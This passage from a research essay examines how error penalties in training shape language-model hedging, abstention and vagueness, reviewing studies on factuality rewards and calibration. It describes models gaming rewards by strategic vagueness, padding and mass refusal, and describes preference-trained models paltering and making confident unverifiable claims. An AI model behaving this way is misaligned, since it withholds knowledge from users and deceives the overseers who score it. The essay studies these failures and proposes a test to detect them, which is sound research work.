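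Caution could spread through a shared internal mechanism. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons for a model to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one phrase, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. For each reason, they calculated a direction by taking the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

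Adding any of these directions to Qwen3-4B's activations could make the model decline questions it should have answered. Adding the direction for one reason to decline also changed how often the model declined for other reasons. Training a model to be more cautious when it lacks knowledge could therefore also make it more cautious about ambiguous or sensitive questions. But Itai and colleagues edited activations directly, and ordinary training may not have the same effect.

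The spread matters for claims that nobody can check. No certificate for such a claim could pass, so *p* is 0, and the baseline predicts that the model will learn to give whichever unchecked response earns the most. If that response is "I don't know", the model will learn to decline those questions, and it could start declining questions the overseer can check too. Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention runs used only problems with a known answer, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

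*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that larger models and stronger reasoners did not consistently handle unanswerable questions better. In the same paper, a 3-billion-parameter model trained specifically to decline such questions and explain what was missing matched or beat much larger models.

### How well hedges mark errors

The released models that researchers have recently tested hedge too little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. They asked each question in full and again with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two people marked whether each answer was right and whether it included a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

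The models hedged about 17% of the answers they attempted, and about 44% of attempted answers were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Using hedges to predict which answers were wrong scored 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5.

Removing the subject of a question should have made the models less sure. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of these incomplete questions. When they guessed and were wrong, they hedged 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated what they had assumed or noted that something was missing in fewer than 6% of their attempts.

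The study probably understates how much doubt the models express. The markers did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, and the models were prompted to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and none was a proprietary system. The study did not compare models trained with and without error penalties, so it can't show how a penalty affects hedging.

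Hedges are informative only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so a model's overall hedging rate is a poor measure of their usefulness. If a model opened every answer with "I may be wrong, but", the warning would appear on all 44 wrong answers and all 56 right ones, and wouldn't help the reader tell them apart. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so a hedge was 2.2 times as likely on a wrong answer. If models hedged right and wrong answers at the same rate, this ratio would be 1, however high the rate.

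The same calculation works for abstentions, with the questions a model can't answer in place of its errors.

| Model and signal | Questions it fails | Questions it can answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, hedges | 24.7% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| Llama 2, most prudent version, familiar kind of question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 4.3 |
| The same version, different questions | 64.7% | 24.4% | 2.7 |
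| School mathematics, penalty of 2.9 | 11% | 1% | about 11 |
| School mathematics, penalty of 9.4 | 99% or more | 99% or more | about 1 |

The rows define failure differently, so only large differences between them mean much. The row for school mathematics at a penalty of 2.9, for example, counts a problem as failed if the model solved it at most five times out of eight before training. The last two rows, though, come from the same model and task. With a moderate penalty, the model abstained rarely and mostly on hard problems, but with a penalty about three times as large, its abstentions carried no information.

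An overseer can calculate this ratio only where it knows which answers were wrong. On claims it can't check, a model that hedges its errors and a model that hedges at random look the same.

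## Does the penalty make models vague?

A model can lower its risk of error without declining to answer or hedging. If asked about the old Tay Bridge, it can write that the bridge fell "in the 1870s" instead of in 1879. It can also give the year but leave out any less certain details, or fill the answer with safe remarks about Victorian engineering. Each of these makes the answer less useful, but a trainer who counts only errors will see an improvement.

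### How a factuality reward works

Trainers often score long answers with a measure called factual precision. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a program searches the web for evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the search results support it. If the answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *F* of them, its precision is *F*/*T*.

An answer with one safe fact has a precision of 1/1 = 1.00. An answer with fifty claims, two of them wrong, has a precision of 48/50 = 0.96. The model therefore gets a higher reward for stating one fact than for stating 48 facts and making two mistakes.

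Scoring an answer by precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, also discourages the model from adding claims. If the evidence supports nine of an answer's ten claims, an eleventh raises the expected score only if the evidence is more than 90% likely to support it. The trainer sets this threshold when using an ordinary error penalty, but with precision it rises as the answer improves. Once every claim is supported, adding one that is 99% likely to be supported lowers the expected score.

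VeriScore, a common tool for measuring precision, extracts only the claims it considers verifiable. It neither rewards nor penalizes the rest of the text, so *u* is 0 there. But a web search can't settle every claim that looks verifiable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that VeriScore treats a true claim like a false one if the search finds no support for it. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The claim about Dundee's newspapers would probably count as an error even if it were true, so this reward discourages obscure facts as well as false claims.

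### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to reward accuracy without encouraging thin answers. They warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to give shorter, less detailed answers, and that one also rewarded for detail may pad its answers. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

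Their reward has three parts, for precision, detail and relevance:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*J*

Adding 1 to *T* avoids dividing by zero, but it also changes the incentive. One safe fact now scores 1/2 = 0.50, and the fifty-claim answer scores 48/51 = 0.941. Only very short answers lose their advantage, because seventeen safe facts still score slightly more, at 17/18 = 0.944. The logarithm increases with the number of supported claims, by less for each additional one. *J* is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The trainer sets the weights λ and μ.

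Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward and tested the results on six sets of questions.

| What the reward covered | Precision | Supported claims per answer | How often a judge preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
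| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with a larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision and 23% in detail, comes from the version that rewards precision and relevance but not detail. Rewarding detail but not relevance produced the most precise but least popular answers, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant.

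These results only partly support the warning about short answers. The model rewarded for precision alone made more supported claims than before, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator, but its answers became less relevant. At an earlier stage of training, the researchers had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter.

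A count of supported claims is also a poor measure of how specific each claim is. "The bridge fell in the 1870s" and "the bridge fell in 1879" each count as one supported claim, so a model could replace every exact year in an answer with a decade without lowering the count. Chen and colleagues used automatic graders for all the scores and had no people check the answers.

### Five methods under the same conditions

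In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce this method and four others. They first followed each paper's set-up as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce the published results for any method. They then used each of the five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results on the same four sets of questions. None significantly beat the untrained model overall.

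This is weak evidence about Chen and colleagues' method, because full training might have done much better. The reproduction ran 400 training steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In a test closer to the original, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains. The number of supported claims fell slightly, from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general requests.

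The reproduction does confirm that the reward favors padding. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because the precision term far outweighed the relevance term. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. However, padding was at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers, appearing in up to 46% of biographies, so it may be a habit the model already had and the reward didn't discourage. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general requests. Those drops are upper limits, since only 55% of the removals matched the human labels.

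Precision can be very misleading on its own. After training with a method called FAITH, a model's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3, and it gave 0.4 supported facts per person instead of 12. Yet it had the highest precision of all the models on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, so a trainer who chose between models on precision alone would have picked it. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to training examples with very short answers, so an error penalty probably didn't cause it.

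Another method, KnowRL, gives a right answer 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so refusing scores better on average unless the model is more than two thirds sure. The first four attempts to reproduce it ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth, which added an initial round of supervised training and used a lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2%. The version that KnowRL's developers released refused 93% of 500 hard questions, up from 10% before training, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the measure counted only the questions it answered.

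FactAlign had a more encouraging result. Its training favors answers that combine high precision with many supported claims. The released model made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from (45 compared with 46), but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. When the researchers retrained the method themselves without part of its data, the resulting model was worse than the starting model. Still, the released model shows that training can reduce errors without making answers less detailed.

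### A penalty for thin answers that was too small

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a harsher reward and saw a stronger effect. A long answer earned 1 point if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise. The researchers also subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers that gave little information.

That wasn't enough because each added claim is another chance for the answer to fail. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. An answer with 5 claims then passes 77% of the time, and one with 16 claims passes 44% of the time. Even after losing the full 0.2 points, the short answer averages 0.57, compared with 0.44 for the long one. The long answer scores higher only if each claim is much less likely to fail. If each has a 99% chance of passing, the long answer averages 0.85 and the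 short one 0.75.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which also summarized its reasoning for the judge. They tested each version on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers several paragraphs long. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Questions | Version | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
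| Biographies | Before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| | Trained | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| | Trained, with summary | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact | Before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| | Trained | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| | Trained, with summary | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

On biographies, most of the original model's claims were wrong, so shortening the answers mainly removed errors. The version with summaries even gave more correct facts than the original model. On LongFact, the original model was already right about 90% of the time, and shortening its answers removed about two wrong claims but also six to ten correct ones, most of which a reader would probably want.

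Refusals explain part of the drop on biographies, since the trained models declined about 30% of them. But even if the refusals contained no claims, the remaining biographies would average 7 to 11 claims, well below the original 16.6.

Wang and colleagues call the brief answers an evasive strategy and tried two other ways to stop it. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. The number of claims hardly rose, and they suspect the judge chose the short answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors. In the other, the reward grew with the number of claims relative to the original answer, whether or not the additional claims were true. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers.

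### Honest coarseness and strategic vagueness

A less specific answer can be the most honest one. A model that is only 60% sure the Tay Bridge fell in 1879, but 99% sure of the decade, is right to say "in the 1870s". If it is 95% sure of the year but gives only the decade because it might lose points for giving the year, it is being strategically vague, even though its answer and score are the same as in the first case.

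An error penalty encourages a model to be vague both when it is unsure of the precise answer and when it is nearly certain. If a correct claim scores 1 and a wrong one loses 3, a model that is 99% sure of an event's decade scores 0.99 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.96 on average by naming the decade. Naming the year scores 0.80 on average if the model is 95% sure of it and −0.60 if it is 60% sure. The decade scores higher in both cases because the reward gives a correct decade as much credit as a correct year.

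A trainer can correct this by giving fewer points for coarse answers. If a correct decade gets half a point, naming the decade scores about 0.47 on average, and naming the year scores higher on average whenever the model is more than about 87% sure of it. The trainer then has to decide how many points each level of detail should get, and the overseer has to be able to check the detailed answer.

### Widening an answer until it is reliable enough

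One method produces coarse answers deliberately and ties their width to the model's own uncertainty. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, start from the observation that people who are unsure often give a less precise answer instead of adding "probably". Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
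3. Start with the most common answer and add the groups closest to it in meaning, forming larger and larger sets.
4. Have a language model write a statement for each set that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
5. Use questions with known answers to find how large a share of the 100 answers a set must cover for its statement to be true as often as the trainer wants.

Suppose a model is asked for the largest city in the United States and usually answers Los Angeles, but sometimes New York or Chicago. If the set contains Los Angeles and New York, the method produces the statement that the largest city is on the coast, which is true even though the model's most common answer was wrong. In the third step, closeness in meaning matters more than frequency. If the model's main answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model answers 2016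 more often than 2019, because a statement covering 2019 and 2020 is easier to write.

The fifth step uses ideas from conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that use solved examples to put a limit on a system's error rate. The limit applies to the average over many similar questions and doesn't guarantee the answer to any one of them.

The researchers tested the method with a small Llama 3 model on SimpleQA. The model's statements were true more often when they were less specific, and the error rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. By answering less specifically, the small model could outscore the much larger GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of these questions right. The comparison favors the small model, because GPT-4o had to give the exact answer.

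Widening a claim can make it uninformative. An earlier version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues includes examples from a model trained to do the rewriting in one step. When instructed to be somewhat confident, the model changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say that he was born in 1994. When instructed to be confident, it wrote that his birthday was not a typical or common birthdate, which is almost impossible to get wrong but gives the reader no useful information. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level, so it had learned to widen only some claims. The researchers deliberately chose a measure of truth that does not penalize general answers, and training on that measure alone would favor empty statements.

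The method's coarse answers are honest as long as the 100 samples reflect what the model knows. If earlier training had taught the model to answer vaguely, the samples would be vague too. Like any test of calibration, the fifth step needs questions with known answers.

### Vagueness from different aims

A speaker can also have reason to be vague when there is no penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a founding paper on what economists call cheap talk. In their model, an informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who can't check it and then chooses an action that affects them both. There is no penalty for lying, but the listener knows that they want slightly different things.

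In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to choose exactly that number, and the speaker wants the listener to choose one that is higher by a fixed bias *b*. A garage might know the right amount to spend on a repair, anywhere up to £1,000, and want the customer to spend £100 more, so *b* is 0.1. If the customer believed exact figures, the garage would add £100 to each. The customer would come to expect this and subtract it, the garage would add more, and exact figures would become meaningless.

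The customer can still believe a coarse message. In the most informative equilibrium, the garage says only whether the right amount is below or above £300, and the customer spends the midpoint of that range, which is £150 or £650. If the right amount is exactly £300, the garage would like the customer to spend £400, which is £250 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Below £300 it prefers the £150 response and above £300 it prefers the £650 one, so it gains nothing by lying.

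For a bias of *b*, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 here. With a bias below 1/12 the speaker can use three or more messages, and with a bias of 1/4 or more it can convey nothing. Such a speaker becomes more specific only if its aims move closer to the listener's or the listener gains some way to check what it says. Lowering the penalty for errors would not have this effect.

The theory assumes a listener who knows the speaker's bias and allows for it. Raters in preference training may not, and a speaker can then do better with a confident falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* also measured two subtler faults before and after preference training. One is weasel words, which avoid a firm commitment, as in "studies suggest it may help in some cases". The other is paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high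 risk.

| Benchmark | Increase in weasel words | Increase in paltering |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace (shopping advice) | 26.8% | 57.8% |
| BullshitEval (100 kinds of assistant) | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Political Neutrality | 9.8% | 4.1% |

Training for approval therefore made models vaguer in some ways, although it did not penalize errors as such. But it made them much more definite about the product feature the shopper had asked about. When Llama 3 8B had no information on whether a product had the feature, it claimed the feature was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. The share of answers that left the question open fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The shopper could see only the price, so the model could make confident claims about anything else without being caught.

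The estimated harm of paltering to shoppers' decisions also nearly doubled after training, while weasel words no longer had a measurable effect. These labels are uncertain, however. A language model assigned them, and it matched the majority of human labelers 70% to 90% of the time, but those labelers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

### What people leave out when they lie

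Research on human liars suggests that a speaker might instead stay specific but avoid details that someone could check. According to the verifiability approach to lie detection, truthful people give details that an investigator can verify because they want their story confirmed. Liars want to be believed without getting caught, so the theory says they give details that no one can verify (Markowitz and Levine, 2026, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*). A truthful suspect might say that he paid by card at a particular café at noon, while a liar might describe a long walk alone in the rain.

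*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, found that truthful people gave more verifiable details than liars, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). If the number of details follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen truthful person would give more of them than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time. A second meta-analysis, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, covered 1,532 people and found a similar difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

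The evidence for the other half of the theory, that liars give more uncheckable details, is much weaker. The larger meta-analysis found no evidence for it. *Applying the verifiability approach to deception detection in alibi witness situations* describes one experiment with pairs of people in which liars did give more, but on the whole they seem to leave out checkable details without replacing them with uncheckable ones.

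Replication has also weakened the main finding. In one direct replication, some students stole an exam and lied about it while others described ordinary activities on campus. The difference in verifiable details was 0.49, less than half the 1.14 of the original study. Counting all details, verifiable or not, separated the groups better, with a difference of 0.80. The first meta-analysis recommends larger samples and independent replications.

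If models behaved like these liars, an overseer could treat a lack of checkable detail as a warning sign. The sign would be weak, and it might disappear if training rewarded models for avoiding it. In people, the difference between liars and truth-tellers was smaller when experimenters gave participants an incentive to appear credible, and a model in training always has such an incentive.

Language models are no better at using the sign. Markowitz and Levine gave four models the main publications on seven theories of deception and asked them to judge whether 700 statements were truthful. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them. With the verifiability approach, they called only 32.2% of the statements truthful, so the theory mostly biased them toward calling statements deceptive.

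### Asking again when specificity is safe

Strategic vagueness requires a model to know more than it says and to use imprecise language to its advantage. Some models can exploit other people's imprecise language in a similar way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as they could while complying with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave the user a single object in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately, it always correctly said that the user wanted more than one. The experiment doesn't show that training makes a model's own claims vague, because the model got its goal from the prompt and the vague word was the user's.

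A direct test would be to ask the same model the same question twice, once under the usual penalty and once with no penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose training used a penalty of 3, and the model gave only a decade when asked 100 questions about dates. The experimenter then asks for the exact year, tells the model that wrong answers won't be penalized, and compares its answers with the correct years.

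| Exact years right | What the model probably knew |
|---|---|
| About 10% | Nothing beyond the decade, since a random guess within it is right one time in ten |
| 60% | More than it said, but too little to justify an exact answer at this penalty |
| 95% | The year, which it held back |

More specific answers without a penalty don't by themselves show strategic vagueness, because even an honest model should guess when wrong answers aren't penalized. The experimenter should check how often the specific answers are true. At a penalty of 3, a model should give a specific answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so a success rate of 60% fits honest coarseness and one of 95% points to strategic vagueness. Because an average can reflect a mixture of the two, the experimenter should also ask each question several times and look separately at the ones on which the model keeps giving the same year.

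None of the factuality experiments described here included this test. The LongFact results would be a good place to start, since the original Qwen3-4B gave about twenty correct facts per answer and one of the trained versions gave eleven. If the trained model could supply the missing facts when asked, about as accurately as the ones it had volunteered, that would show it had left out things it knew.

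The model also has to treat the second question as safe. If training has made vagueness a habit, a sentence in the prompt may not undo it, and the test would underestimate the model's knowledge. The experimenter could put the same questions to the model as it was before training, or briefly retrain the vague model with a reward for exact answers on other topics. If the retrained model then gives exact years on topics outside the retraining, it had them all along.

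For claims that the overseer can't check, the experimenter needs the answers the overseer lacked. A developer could hide some archive records from the overseer during training and use them only to test whether a model that gives vague answers about Dundee's newspapers could give specific, correct ones.
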